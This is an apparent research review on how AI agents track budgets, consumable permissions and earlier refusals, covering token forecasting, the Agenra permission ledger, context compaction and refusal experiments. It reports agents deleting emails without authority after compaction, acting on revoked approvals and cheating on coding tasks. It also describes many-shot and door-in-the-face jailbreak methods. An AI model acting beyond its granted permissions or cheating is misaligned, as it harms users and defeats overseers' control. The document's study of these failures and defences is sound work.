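| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Kept closest to the limit | Failed to regulate its searches |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Kept second closest | Failed |
| Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Often exceeded the limit, even at prices above $50 | Failed |
| Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B | Responded only weakly to the price | Failed |

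When told how much of their budget remained, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still systematically exceeded their budgets. The paper's formula gives a negative remainder once a model overspends, so some models presumably read that they had a negative number of searches left and still requested another.

Wu and colleagues interpret the failures in the other version as "poor internal budget tracking". But both versions state the number of searches made, so the models didn't have to remember or count them. They had to divide the budget by the price of a search and subtract the number already made. The experiment therefore tests whether a model works out its remaining allowance, not whether it knows how much it has used.

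The answer format may have made this harder. The prompt for Gemma has the model state whether it needs the tool before giving its reasoning. Unless the model also reasons before this formatted answer, it has to do the arithmetic in its activations. Asking for the calculation first would show whether the models can't work out how much is left or don't try. If they wrote down the right number and still overspent, the problem would be in how they act on it.

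The models also used their searches inefficiently. Wu and colleagues compared each model's choices with an ideal allocation that gives the searches to the questions where they help most. At the tightest budgets, GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral sometimes picked the most useful search, but all the models prioritised poorly when they had more searches. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the ideal allocation uses hindsight while the model sees one question at a time. Most models gained slightly less from searching when the prompt mentioned costs, and Llama and Mistral gained much less.

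Wu and colleagues also trained probes, which were small neural networks, to predict from a model's last-layer activations whether it could answer a question adequately without the tool. For GPT-OSS on this task, the AUC was 0.78. Software then gave the available searches to the questions with the highest predicted need. With a budget that covered 40% of the questions, this raised Gemma's accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.71. The software had an advantage over the model because it could rank all 500 questions at once. The probe measures whether the model needs help with the current question, while the software keeps count of the searches.

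The researchers could turn this into a test of tracking by putting all the questions in one conversation, so that the earlier searches are part of the history, and comparing three prompts. The first would state the remaining budget, the second only the number of searches made, and the third neither. If a model kept to its limit as well with the third prompt as with the second, it must have worked out the count itself, either by recounting the searches or by keeping a running total.

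### Asking agents what they still need

An agent that knows how much it has used can still run out if it misjudges how much the rest of the task will take. It can finish only if the amount it has used plus the amount it still needs is within the limit ($C_k + R_k \le B$). Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can forecast $R_k$.

The researchers do this in two stages, rollout and replay. During rollout, the agent works on a task without managing a budget, and the researchers record every turn and the resources it uses. During replay, they show the same model the record up to turn $k$ and ask how much more it will need to finish. The model gives a lower and an upper bound, or answers "impossible" if it thinks the agent can't finish within the limit. The researchers repeat this for every turn except the last. They keep the stages separate because forecasting also uses tokens, which would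 otherwise count toward the task's total.

| Environment | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that need several searches | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Fix bugs in real software | Based on median token use, with at most 160 turns |
| Warehouse | Manage a company's stock and reach a cash target | Dollars, weeks and storage space |

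The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each did 128 runs in every environment except SWE-bench, where it did 64.

For runs that succeeded, an interval from $L$ to $H$ receives the score

$$S_k = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{H - L}{R_k}\right) & \text{if } L \le R_k \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent uses 1,000 more tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6 and one of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8. A forecast of 1,050 to 1,150 scores 0 because it misses the true value, and one of 0 to 2,000 scores 0 because it is too wide. Answering "impossible" also scores 0 if the run succeeded.

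Every question includes the amount used so far. In the token tasks, the prompt lists the tokens used in each turn, so the model at most has to add them up. In Warehouse, the prompt gives the totals. This is enough information for a simple forecast. If an agent has spent \$100,000 in 4 of 12 turns, it will need another \$200,000 at the same rate. Lin and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation as a baseline in Warehouse. The models' forecasts were usually better than the baseline for storage space, particularly early in a run, but for dollars the baseline was often as good.

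The replay stage could also test how accurately the model reports its past use. Researchers could leave out the list, ask how much of its allowance the agent has used so far, and compare the answer with the log.

### Optimistic forecasts and late alarms

The models that did best at the tasks weren't always the best forecasters. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the tasks, but its intervals contained the true value only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and its intervals were right 44.3% of the time. (The paper also lists an average reward, but in places this is higher than the share of correct intervals, so it can't be a simple average of the score above.)

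Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and forecasting, but they define forecasting in one place as how often the intervals are right and in another as how well models predict whether a run will succeed. They also say the correlation covers 20 combinations of model and environment, although the five Warehouse combinations have no success rate. The other 15 in their table give a correlation of about 0.45 for either measure. That is still fairly loose, and its strength is uncertain with so few combinations.

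In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it. An agent that made this error would overrun its limit even with a correct count of what it had used, because it would expect the rest of the task to use less than it does.

The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success over 70% of the time after the agent had used 60% of its budget. Their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of a run.

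Even so, their warnings could save a lot of tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The share of tokens saved in failed runs would have ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 64% for GPT-5.2 Instant. Stopping early would also have ended some runs that were going to succeed, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

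The savings can be this large even though models recognise failure late, partly because a single early forecast of "impossible" stops a run, even if the model would have revised that forecast a turn later. The 70% figure, in contrast, is an average over all forecasts at that stage. The savings were largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where runs are short. The savings are calculated without subtracting the tokens needed to question the model after every turn.

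### Forecasts before the work begins

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, let agents look around a software project and then asked them to predict their token use before they started fixing a bug. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model systematically underestimated its use. The predictions were better for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads.

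Some of the error is unavoidable because the same agent can solve the same problem in different ways. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems. Among a model's four runs on a problem, the longest typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. But token use also showed large, stable differences between problems. The highest average for a problem was about 7 million tokens above the lowest, so a good forecaster should be able to do better than 0.39.

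Human experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need were also a weak guide to token use. Of the problems that experts expected to take over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. A method outside the agent might give a better forecast. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a 2026 study of token spending in coding tasks, describes an inexpensive way to predict the cost of a new task.

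Input tokens make up most of the cost because the software sends the whole history to the model again in every round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the total input is 55,000 tokens after 10 rounds and 210,000 after 20. Because doubling the number of rounds almost quadruples the total input, an error in predicting the number of rounds leads to a larger percentage error in predicting tokens.

Counting resent text against the budget could help test whether agents track their token use. Suppose one agent builds up a history of 10,000 tokens in 5 equal rounds, and another does so in 20, with the whole history resent each round. The first has used 30,000 input tokens and the second 105,000. Both histories end at the same token position, so a probe that distinguishes the two amounts can't be relying on position alone. It might still be relying on the number of rounds, which researchers could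 vary separately by changing how much text each round adds.

### Training models to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts in a simpler version of Sokoban. They first showed it the right answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward narrow intervals that contained the true value.

Training on examples alone raised the model's accuracy at predicting whether a run could succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were possible and half impossible, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. A starting accuracy of 25.5% suggests the untrained model often didn't give a valid answer, and part of the gain probably came from learning the format.

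Forecasting the amount was harder. The untrained model's intervals contained the true value 10.5% of the time, compared with 47% after both stages of training. The 47% figure, which Lin and colleagues call a cap, is for one model on one task. The same model reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% when forecasting costs in Warehouse. In Sokoban, it could also exceed 90% by giving very wide intervals, but these are of little use with a budget of 2,500 tokens.

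Reinforcement learning without the examples failed completely, with the model either learning to answer "impossible" every time or giving answers in an invalid format. Skills learned on one task also transferred poorly to another, where the trained models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the first. This suggests that they had mostly learned how much of the budget a particular task tends to use, rather than a general way of estimating their needs.

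### Models that report their own token use

Developers can also train a model to follow a budget as it reasons. In *BudgetThinker* (2025), software inserts special tokens into the model's reasoning when seven eighths of the budget remain, then six eighths, and so on down to one eighth, and cuts the reasoning off at the limit. The model learns what these special tokens mean but doesn't need to keep count itself, because the software counts the tokens used.

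The Chinese company ByteDance released Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on 20 August 2025 (ByteDance Seed, *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn*, 2025). A user can set a token budget for the model's reasoning, and the model itself regularly interrupts this reasoning to report how many tokens it has used. FriendliAI's *Seed OSS 36B Instruct*, a copy of the developer's description, shows an example with a budget of 512 tokens.

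| Report | Tokens used | Tokens remaining | Increase since the last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 129 | 383 | 129 |
| Second | 258 | 254 | 129 |
| Third | 393 | 119 | 135 |

After the third report, the model writes that it has used up its budget and starts its answer. The used and remaining amounts always add up to 512, so the subtraction is correct. But no published study appears to have compared the used amounts with real token counts, so it is unclear whether they are correct.

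vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B*, a guide to running the model, includes an example that gives reason to doubt that the model counts its reasoning tokens correctly. The model's first report is that it has used 138 tokens, but it comes after only 38 words of reasoning. English text usually has somewhat more tokens than words, so the true number should be around 50. The count might include some of the prompt, although the budget is for reasoning. A single example can't show how accurate the reports usually are.

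The reported numbers rise by regular amounts, and in both examples the first is close to 128, a quarter of the budget. ByteDance Seed trained the model extensively on budgets in multiples of 512 tokens, so the model may instead have learned which numbers usually appear in these reports. It could then produce a plausible sequence without measuring how much it has written. Alternatively, it might read its token position, or start from its previous report and estimate how much it has written since.

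Researchers could distinguish these explanations by editing a report while the model is reasoning. Suppose they change the first report from 129 tokens used and 383 remaining to 200 used and 312 remaining, and the model then writes another 129 tokens. The next report should be about 329 tokens used if the model adds the new text to its last report, or about 258 if it uses its token position. Researchers could also test for a memorised sequence by forcing the model to report sooner or later than usual. A model that was measuring its use would adjust the number to the amount of text, while one repeating a memorised sequence would not.

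## Permissions that are used up

An agent that miscounts its tokens may run out or stop too early, while one that miscounts its permissions may delete a file or send an email without authority. Many permissions, such as permission to read a user's calendar, are standing and can be used any number of times. A permission to send three emails is consumable, because each email uses up part of it. To stay within a consumable permission, the agent has to know both what the user granted and how much of it earlier actions have used.

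| Permission | Example | What decides whether the agent may act |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Read the calendar | The grant alone |
| Single approval | Send this report once | Whether the agent has already sent it |
| Quota | Send three emails | The number sent so far |
| Consent that lapses | Send emails until Friday, unless the user objects | The date, and whether the user has objected |

Approvals are common in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that pause an agent to ask a person for approval.

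An agent can work out from its own history whether it has used up an approval or a quota, but that history may not show that the user has withdrawn consent. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact the approval depended on, could change before the agent acted. When notice of the change arrived in time, the GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models almost never acted without authority, while Qwen and Gemma did so more often. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking.

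### Agenra's permission ledger

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for consumable permissions and software that enforces its policies. The call checker is written in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs.

In Agenra, each permission specifies an action, the objects it covers and a quota, which is one use by default. The software keeps a counter for every permission. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks the permissions in order and deducts a use from the first one that covers the call and has uses left. It does this on two lists, one for what the user permits and one for what the application permits. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the agent can send only one. The software deducts the use before it runs the tool and does not restore it if the tool fails.

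Under these rules, widening a permission can break a job that worked before. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either file.

| Call | Original permissions: (1) B, (2) A | Widened permissions: (1) A or B, (2) A |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Charged to permission 1? No, to permission 2 | Charged to permission 1 |
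| Delete B | Charged to permission 1 | Blocked: permission 1 has no uses left and permission 2 doesn't cover B |

The agent has more permissions than before but can no longer delete A and then B. It can also delete A twice, once under each permission, which nobody intended. Deleting B and then A would still work, so a test that used that order would miss the problem.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up can't always prevent this. Suppose one permission allows A or B, another allows A or C, and each can be used once. If the agent does A first, the software has to count this against one of them without knowing whether B or C comes next, and either choice could turn out to be wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues take this result from earlier work on licences for digital media.

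The used amount is therefore a set of counters, one per permission. To reconstruct them from a transcript, an agent would need the ordered list of permissions and the charging rule. With the widened permissions, an agent that counts deletions per file will have the right counts but still wrongly expect to be able to delete B. If an agent counts only the emails that went out, its count will differ from Agenra's after a failed send.

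### Checking a change to the permissions

Agenra can check in advance whether a change to the permissions would break existing jobs. Write $u$ for the counters under the old permissions and $v$ for those under the new ones. The check looks for a relation $R$, a set of pairs $(u, v)$, that contains the starting pair and satisfies the following condition:

$$(u,v) \in R \ \text{ and } \ u \xrightarrow{\text{call}} u' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \xrightarrow{\text{call}} v' \ \text{ for some } v' \text{ with } (u',v') \in R$$

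Whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones must allow it too, and the resulting counters must again form a pair in $R$. If such a relation exists, the new permissions allow every sequence of calls that the old ones allowed. The relation is called a simulation because the new ledger can match the old one step by step.

The widened permissions fail this check. Both ledgers start at $(0,0)$. Deleting A takes the old counters to $(0,1)$ and the new ones to $(1,0)$, so $R$ would have to contain that pair. The old permissions then allow the agent to delete B, but the new ones don't, so no suitable relation exists.

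Some changes don't require a search for a relation. Shivakumar and colleagues proved that an agent keeps all its old jobs if someone raises a quota, adds a permission to the end of the list, or swaps two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call. For other changes to finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it.

They also proved that no counter exceeds its quota, and that the agent can use an approval for one exact call only once, even if the tool fails. The proofs about changed permissions cover failed calls and details the agent discovers during the job, such as an email address. These proofs assume calls run one at a time and outside services return the same results under the old and new permissions. The Python code that translates policies and runs the tools must also work correctly, every relevant action must go through the checker, and the tools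 must do only what the application has declared.

A change that preserves old jobs can still be unsafe, so safety needs a separate check. For example, adding a second permission for A to the end of the original list passes the check for preserving old jobs, but it lets the agent delete A twice.

In a test of 51 changes, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old jobs and none of the 30 that didn't. Simple rules were enough for 16 of the 21, and the other five needed a proposed relation. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote these changes themselves, so the test doesn't show how often developers make harmful ones. Agenra also certified a real change, in which the app builder Dyad raised its quota of free agent messages from five to ten. However, Dyad refunds failed messages and renews the quota periodically, and the Agenra version did neither.

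### Research on revoking permissions

Agenra is unusual in tracking how agents use up their permissions. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, classified 435 works (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 72 with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action. The survey found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them during use, let them expire, or check whether the authority behind an action was still current.

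These numbers depend on how the researchers searched and on their judgement. A second coder's labels for properties such as authority agreed with theirs at 0.74 on a sample of 236 works. But they searched specifically for work on governing stored information, so the sample probably overstates how common such work is.

The survey describes a few exceptions. In one system, an agent's delegated authority expires within a fixed time after its parent agent stops responding. Another limits authority by the number of actions, so a fast agent can't do more damage than a slow one before revocation takes effect.

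Ding and colleagues also describe how an agent can use the same permission twice. If software restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint, the agent may write a slightly different version of a request it has already made, and the outside service treats this as a new request.

### When the record of use disappears

Compaction can cause a similar problem, as it can with a risk budget. A mail assistant that has sent all three of its allowed emails will appear to have three left if the summary leaves out the sent emails. If the summary includes them but leaves out the limit, the assistant will have no reason to ask before sending another.

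A summary can also turn a single approval into a standing permission, for example by shortening "yes, send this report" to "the user approves of sending reports". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents' long-term memories. When software merged memories, it kept claims but dropped their sources' limits on how those claims could be used. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

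Some software deletes old tool calls without summarising them. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that removes "stale" calls and their results as the context window fills up. An old search result may well be stale, but an email sent at the start of the job still counts towards the limit. The same announcement introduces a memory tool that stores files outside the context window. An agent could use a file to record how much of its allowance it has used, if it remembered to update the file.

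### Limits that agents forget

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the other 75, so losing the instruction made a violation much more likely. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

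Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and found that summaries and other shortened versions kept only 17% of them on average. Frontier models in real work seem to do better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 coding sessions with real users and found that summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions. But many of those instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of these, compared with 37% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone.

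Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and two from the tenth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

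These experiments measure whether an agent retains its limits, not whether it retains the amount used. The two could need different remedies. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any constraints from each user message to a separate list, which the harness added to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints. But the small model reads only what the user writes, so the assistant would keep the limit of three emails and have no record that it had already sent three.

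An agent can sometimes recover the count from its surroundings. Salle and colleagues suggest that compaction does little harm to many coding tasks because the agent can reread its files. A mail assistant could check the sent folder. But the folder might also contain emails the user sent, with nothing to show which emails used up an approval.

### Testing whether agents count their own permissions

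No published experiment appears to have tested whether models keep to a quota of permitted actions by counting the actions they have taken, or probed their activations for the number of actions left. Probes exist for related kinds of permission.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) created pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy, that determines whether an action is authorised. They applied a linear probe to the residual stream after the agent had reasoned about an action but before it wrote the tool call. The probe separated unauthorised actions from other actions, including the same actions when authorised, with an AUC of 0.94. It flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of the authorised versions.

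They then used the probe to control agents that they had restarted just before a violation. The first time the probe flagged an action, the software steered the model while it rewrote that turn. The software sent any later flagged actions to an approver. This reduced Gemma-4's violation rate from 70% to 9%, and the model still completed all the authorised work. But the fact that determines whether an action is authorised appears in the text, and monitors that read only text distinguished authorised from unauthorised versions at least as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore detect how the model has interpreted a stated rule, and these tasks don't require the model to count.

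Two other studies examined standing permissions. *Permit* (2026) found that stating a user's access level in the prompt shifts the model's hidden states in a structured way. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different permissions produced distinguishable clusters of activations in the middle and later layers.

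A small behavioural test of counting could reuse the matched histories of sent emails and saved drafts described earlier. It would need only six kinds of history, each with eight calls to the mail program before the next request.

| Emails sent | Limit of three | Limit of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Send | Send |
| 3 | Ask | Send |
| 4 | Ask | Ask |

An assistant that just becomes more cautious after sending several emails would behave the same way in both columns. Fifty histories of each kind would take 300 short runs. Repeating the runs with a printed total would show whether errors come from counting or from applying the rule. In a third version, the harness would delete the old calls and keep the limit. A careful assistant should then ask, because it would have no record of how many emails it has sent.

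Single approvals allow an even simpler comparison. Suppose each approval covers only the next email, and a second approval adds nothing if the first is still unused. The assistant then has no approval left after "approve, approve, send", but has one after "approve, send, approve". Both histories contain the same events and can have the same length. To tell them apart, the assistant only has to check whether an email came after the latest approval, which requires no counting.

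*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) averaged a model's activations over the words of a proposed action and trained linear probes to predict whether the action was still valid after the earlier steps of a plan. Researchers could use the same method on the mail assistant, with the next email as the proposed action. They could train the probe on histories with a limit of three emails and test it on histories with a limit of four. A probe that had learned only the number sent would wrongly classify a permitted fourth email as forbidden. If the probe passed this test, patching the cache could show whether the assistant recounts the sent emails each time or keeps a running total.

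### Who should keep the count

Outside software is better for enforcing a limit. Its count doesn't depend on the agent's context, so compaction can't erase it, and the agent can't overlook it the way the inbox agent sometimes overlooked a repeated instruction. Santos-Grueiro's system issues single-use approvals, and a service uses up each one in the same operation that carries out the action. In one set of coding tasks, a service that checked only the state of the files published all twelve changes whose approval the owner had revoked, while the service protected by this system published none.

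An ordinary program, rather than a language model, should count how many times a permission has been used. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the permission checkers of three coding agents, which typically rely on a language model. The checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the user's authorisation. The text did not explicitly prohibit most of those actions, so the checkers had to interpret what the user wanted, which counting uses does not require.

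A ledger can also help the person who approves an agent's actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a ledger that shows how earlier actions bear on the action awaiting approval. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers who saw the same evidence in a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

But software that only blocks calls can't plan the agent's work. If the assistant has three emails left and seven people to write to, it should ask for more before it starts, or write to the most important people first. With the widened permissions in Agenra, an agent that knew what was in the ledger could delete B first and finish the job. An agent that learns of its limit only from a refusal may already have used its permissions badly. This matters less if the agent has a good alternative. After the protected service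 refused their changes, Santos-Grueiro's agents published to a separately authorised test site in eleven of twelve cases, as their instructions allowed.

The harness could help the agent plan by adding the current counters and the permission rules to its input after each call and each compaction. Agents don't always act on the totals they are given, as the coding agents with token budgets showed, so the software would still have to enforce the limit.

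An agent's own count would matter most where the software can't track every action. A mail program's counter will be too low if the agent also sends email through a web browser. An agent that counted the emails it sent both ways could still stop at three.

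## Earlier refusals in a conversation

An agent uses up a permission by acting, but some rules depend on what it has refused to do. Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to send a threatening message, and the assistant refuses. The user then asks for the recipient's home address. Looking up an address is usually harmless, but after refusing the first request, the assistant has good reason to refuse this one too. A rule can set a limit on refusals much as it would on emails.

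### Refusals as evidence about a user

Suppose 1 in 100 users intends harm, and the assistant refuses half of those users' requests but only 5% of everyone else's. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the user intends harm by ten. The probability rises from 1% to 9% after one refusal, 50% after two and 91% after three. Answered requests count in the user's favour, and between three and four of them cancel out one refusal. The assistant would therefore need separate totals of refusals and answers.

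This calculation treats every refusal as independent evidence, which is often wrong. If the assistant misreads an innocent question, the user will probably rephrase it and may be refused again, so three refusals can come from one misunderstanding. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) examines whether models become helpful again once a user explains a harmless purpose. It notes that studies of excessive refusal typically report overall rates rather than how refusals unfold over a conversation.

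### Rules that need a flag or a count

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in its chat apps, mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do this only "as a last resort when multiple attempts at redirection have failed" and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic doesn't specify how many attempts are required, and a refusal that offers the user no other way forward might not count as one. To follow the rule, Claude needs to know roughly how many times it has tried to redirect the user and judge whether trying again would help.

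A later system prompt, dated June and included in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), instead has Claude give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared this with the September prompt for Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had removed that instruction. When he asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model replied that it would redirect the user several times, then warn them, then end the chat. It attributed these rules to an unpublished part of its instructions, but models can be wrong about their own instructions.

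Two other rules in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explicitly depend on an earlier refusal. After refusing a request for child safety reasons, Claude must treat all later requests in the conversation with extreme caution. If it has declined to reproduce song lyrics or a similar text, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions of that request.

| Rule | What Claude needs from the history |
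|---|---|
| End the chat after several failed redirections | Roughly how many have failed |
| Give a single warning before ending the chat | Whether it has given one |
| Be extremely cautious after a child-safety refusal | Whether it has refused for that reason |
| Keep declining versions of a protected text | Whether it has refused, and which text |

Only the first of these rules needs anything like a count. The others need only a flag, though it may have to include the reason for the refusal or the subject of the refusal. A flag that stays on once set belongs to the easiest class of state tracking.

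All four rules apply within one conversation. A user whose chat Claude has ended can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing creates a branch that contains only the refusals before the edited message, so any count based on the transcript falls.

### One earlier refusal compared with none

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides the most direct behavioural evidence. Jordan tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main experiment used 60 requests, each for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Every conversation ended with one of these requests, and only the earlier part of the conversation varied.

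In the first condition, nothing came before the final request. In the second, the model had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. In the third, it had received a more extreme request on the same topic, and in the fourth, one that was just as extreme but on a different topic. The models usually declined these extreme requests. Jordan ran every combination ten times. Two judge models from other companies labelled the final reply, which counted as an answer only if both agreed that it was one.

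The table shows how often each model answered the final request. The last column comes from a separate run, where the rates for asking directly were within 2.1 percentage points of those shown.

| Model | Asked directly | After an unrelated refusal | After a related refusal | After an answered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7% | 16.3% | 32.7% | 0.3% |
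| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% |

The unrelated refusal is the most informative condition, because the final request has nothing to do with what the model declined. It made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer, by 16.8 and 10.7 points. It made all four OpenAI and Google models less willing, along with Haiku, the only Anthropic model that clearly became so. The drops for these five models ranged from 11.8 to 30.5 points. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect. An appendix describes the effect as negative on seven models, but that count includes Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus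 4.8's rate rose slightly.

Most models answered the final request less often after an earlier refusal, but all nine also answered it less often after answering a harmless question, so the drop may not come from refusing. GPT-5 mini answered 33.0% of the requests after an unrelated refusal and only 11.5% after answering a harmless question. Only GPT-5.6 sol was noticeably less willing after a refusal than after an answered question, by about six points. The comparison is imperfect because the answered question was on the same topic as the final request and the refused one wasn't. Jordan points out that it would take another condition, with an answered question on a different topic, to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of topic.

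The increases on the Opus models are easier to attribute to the refused exchange, since an ordinary exchange had the opposite effect, but they might not come from the refusal itself. Jordan suggests that a modest request may look more reasonable after an extreme one, in which case the model would be reacting to the user's message and not to its own reply. Opus 5 also gave at least part of what the extreme requests asked for in many conversations, and the judges scored 81% of its first replies in the unrelated condition as full or partial refusals.

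A smaller experiment used requests from public test sets that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. An earlier answered question made little difference, but an unrelated refusal lowered the rate on all five models that had at least 20 such requests. Jordan's figures imply drops of 5.5 to 27.8 points. Opus 5's rate fell by about 17 points, although it had only 30 requests and received each one once per condition. The effect of a refusal may therefore depend on the kind of request, even within one model. The earlier refused request also came from the same category as the final one here, so it was less unrelated than in the first experiment.

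In the main experiment, all nine models were more likely to answer after a related refusal than after an unrelated one, though for two the difference wasn't statistically clear. A model that only counted its refusals would treat both histories alike, because each usually contains one refusal. So the models must be reacting to something about the earlier exchange besides the number of refusals.

Jordan's experiments can't show whether the number of earlier refusals also matters, because they only compare one refusal with none. In that comparison, a model that counts its refusals would behave the same way as one that records only whether it has refused, or one that looks only at its latest reply. The results show that the models' behaviour depends on conversation history, for one family of English requests and the versions available in August 2026.

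### Varying the number of refusals

A better test would keep the number of exchanges fixed and vary how many ended in a refusal. How the response changed with the number of refusals would help distinguish several possibilities.

| What the model uses | Expected effect of more refusals |
|---|---|
| A flag | A change at the first refusal, then none |
| A limit of three | No change until the third |
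| Accumulated evidence | A further change with each refusal |
| Only its latest reply | A change only if that reply was a refusal |

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes a method that could produce such a curve. It places $k$ harmful requests $x_i$, each with a refusal $y_i$, before the user's request $x$, so that the model receives

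$$[x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x]$$

Jordan cites this work as causal evidence that added refusals make attacks less successful. But increasing $k$ also makes the input longer and adds more harmful requests. To isolate the effect of the refusals, researchers would have to replace some refusals with answers while keeping $k$ the same.

An example's position in the input may matter more than the number of examples. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) added a single example of safe behaviour to inputs that contained between 32 and 256 examples of unsafe behaviour. The safe example's protective effect stayed stable as the number of unsafe examples grew, which would not be expected if models simply weighed the two kinds by number. It also worked better just before the model's reply than earlier in the input. A recent refusal might have a similar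 advantage.

Long conversations provide weaker evidence, because the number of refusals changes along with everything else. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused harmful requests became more likely to comply as a user persisted, but in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models refused more unsafe requests as conversations went on. Jordan also cites a study in which attacks succeeded far less often in conversations that opened with a refusal (6.6% versus 54.7%). However, those refusals weren't randomly assigned, and the requests a model refuses at once are probably the most obviously harmful.

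Repeated abuse is a related trigger for ending a conversation. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks from a user who became more abusive over five turns. They counted how often a model announced unconditionally that it wouldn't continue. Across 384 conversations, this never happened in the first three turns, but it happened 4 times at the fourth turn and 62 times at the fifth.

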